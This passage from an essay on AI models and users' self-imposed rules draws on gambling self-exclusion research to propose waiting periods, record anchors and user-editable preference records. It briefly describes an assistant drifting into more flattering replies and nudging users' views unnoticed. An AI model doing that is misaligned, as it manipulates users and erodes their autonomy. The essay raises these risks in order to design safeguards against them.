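Gambling is a closer comparison, because the people who bind themselves are usually competent throughout. GAMSTOP, a free British service, bars people from online gambling at their own request, and every operator with a British licence has to take part. According to GAMSTOP's *Terms of Use*, a person chooses a ban of six months, one year or five years and can't end it early. When that period ends, the ban stays in place for up to seven more years unless she asks to end it. If she asks, it continues for at least another 24 hours.

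Operators also run their own schemes. The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion* code, the regulator's good-practice guidance, recommends letting customers exclude themselves immediately. To return after the chosen period, a customer has to telephone or come in person, then wait one day. The rule protects her from an impulse without requiring the operator to assess whether she should gamble again, or anyone to decide whether her earlier or current preference is right. An assistant is in no position to decide between those preferences either.

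Self-exclusion seems to help many people, though the evidence is mixed. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* cites a study in which 20.5 per cent of excluded gamblers stopped completely and another 66.5 per cent cut down. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* cites a study of a multi-venue scheme in which about a third of participants gambled at a venue they had banned themselves from. Swedish patients who gambled despite a national ban most often used unregistered websites, according to *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*.

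Self-exclusion looks less effective when studies include a comparison group. In *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers*, the heaviest players who excluded themselves cut their playing time more than similar players who hadn't, but their spending didn't fall any further than the others' did. Heavy players who never signed up also cut back, so a study that followed only the excluded players would have overstated the effect of self-exclusion. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* concludes that research can't yet settle how effective self-exclusion is.

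The length of a ban affects who signs up. German gamblers interviewed for *‘We are not the ones to blame’* wanted a choice. They thought that temporary bans were too short for people with an addiction, but that unlimited bans with high barriers to leaving would put people off.

GAMSTOP offers a five-year gambling ban that renews itself. A person can switch off the renewal only in the last six months of each period, and anyone who forgets is excluded for at least another five years. That may suit a gambler who has relapsed several times, but it would be far too strict for most rules a user might give an assistant.

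### Applying this to Alice

When Alice makes her rule, her assistant could ask how long it should last and how she wants to be able to end it. Suppose she chooses three months and a one-day wait. When she asks for a burger, the assistant reminds her of the rule and says it will drop the rule tomorrow if she still wants it to.

Besides holding back impulsive requests, the wait helps the assistant tell a craving from a real change of mind without judging anyone's reasons. Suppose that 80 of every 100 such requests come from a craving and 20 from a real change of mind, and that nine in ten cravings pass within a day. The next day, 8 people with a craving and all 20 with a real change of mind still want to end the rule, so the probability of a real change has risen from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent.

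Waiting a day does not remove an influence that continues. If the assistant spent months soothing Alice's worries about her health, she will be just as relaxed about them tomorrow. The assistant would do better to show her what it has told her about her diet since she made the rule, or to suggest that she talk to her doctor before ending the rule.

Someone else may also have influenced the original instruction. The isolated user's partner could persuade her to tell the assistant never to help her contact her friends, and a one-day wait would then keep his rule in force for a day after she changed her mind. Scholten and colleagues found that patients, relatives and professionals worried about undue influence at the drafting stage, and suggest involving a neutral party such as a peer support worker. An assistant has no neutral party to call on, but it could at least refuse to bind a user to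 anything that cuts her off from other people or from help.

A rule is also useless if the assistant can't find it when it matters. Nomura and Kanou (2026), in *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem*, argue that the results of crisis plans depend partly on whether staff can access them during a crisis. Alice's rule mentions "unhealthy food" and her request mentions a burger, so an assistant that searches its notes by keyword might miss the rule and place the order.

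Even an assistant that remembers the rule can refuse only its own help. Alice can still open a delivery app, just as the Swedish gamblers turned to unregistered sites. This makes the rule less effective but easier to justify, because she loses a convenience but can still eat what she likes.

### A combined policy

An assistant could combine these methods. It would update low-stakes preferences quickly and ask the user to confirm high-stakes ones. It would discount evidence that its own actions had produced, keep an anchor so that the user could reverse a change, and let her see and edit the record. This combination is an untested proposal. Researchers have tested some of the parts separately, mostly on faces, typing rhythms and invented users, and each part can fail.

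An assistant can adapt quickly to minor preferences about tone, music and layout, where mistakes are easy to correct. But small changes add up. If a user responds well to slightly more flattering replies, the assistant could become much more flattering over a year, even if no single change is important enough to check. The stakes can also change while the preference stays the same. A preference for short answers is usually harmless, but it can be risky when the user asks whether she can take two medicines together.

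Asking the user to confirm an apparent change suits preferences about health, money, relationships and long-held commitments. But if an assistant keeps 40 such records and each produces one false alarm a year, it will ask an unnecessary question about every nine days. Dey and colleagues found that people rarely want such questions about settled preferences. A tired user may start saying yes without reading the question, which makes her answers poor evidence. Saving the less urgent questions for a scheduled review would reduce the interruptions but cause some delay. Neither immediate nor scheduled questions help when a user has been manipulated and sincerely confirms the change.

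The assistant could discount its own influence by giving less weight to choices it prompted. In the dinner example, it might count a dish it had suggested at a quarter of the usual points. But if the user takes all her ideas from the assistant, it would need about 60 requests instead of 14 to detect that she now eats meat. It would also be slow to recognise a real taste for something it had introduced, such as Malian guitar music. And an assistant can discount only the influence it can identify. It can identify which dishes it suggested, but it may not detect that its answers about animal experiments lean one way.

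The assistant would not use the anchor in everyday replies. Now and then, it could show the user how far her current record had moved from the anchor and let her restore any old preference she wanted back. But if the assistant restored old preferences itself whenever it suspected manipulation, or kept reminding a religious convert of her former doubts, the anchor would lock users into their old views and preferences.

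An early record isn't necessarily a good one either. For Charlie, the therapy chatbot's user, it would preserve the unhealthy patterns of thought he endorsed at the start. Replacing the anchor after every confirmed change would avoid this, but slow manipulation would then change the anchor too. The assistant could keep several dated copies, but someone, normally the user, would still have to decide which to trust.

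Letting users see and edit their record is the easiest part to justify. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system stores about them, or opt out altogether. But this works only for written records, and many people will never look at theirs.

If the user can read the record, so can anyone who has their phone. The isolated user's partner could delete her friends from it, or find a note suggesting that he had manipulated her. Such a note could put her in danger, so the assistant may do better to leave its suspicion out of the record, even though it won't have that information the next time she asks for help.
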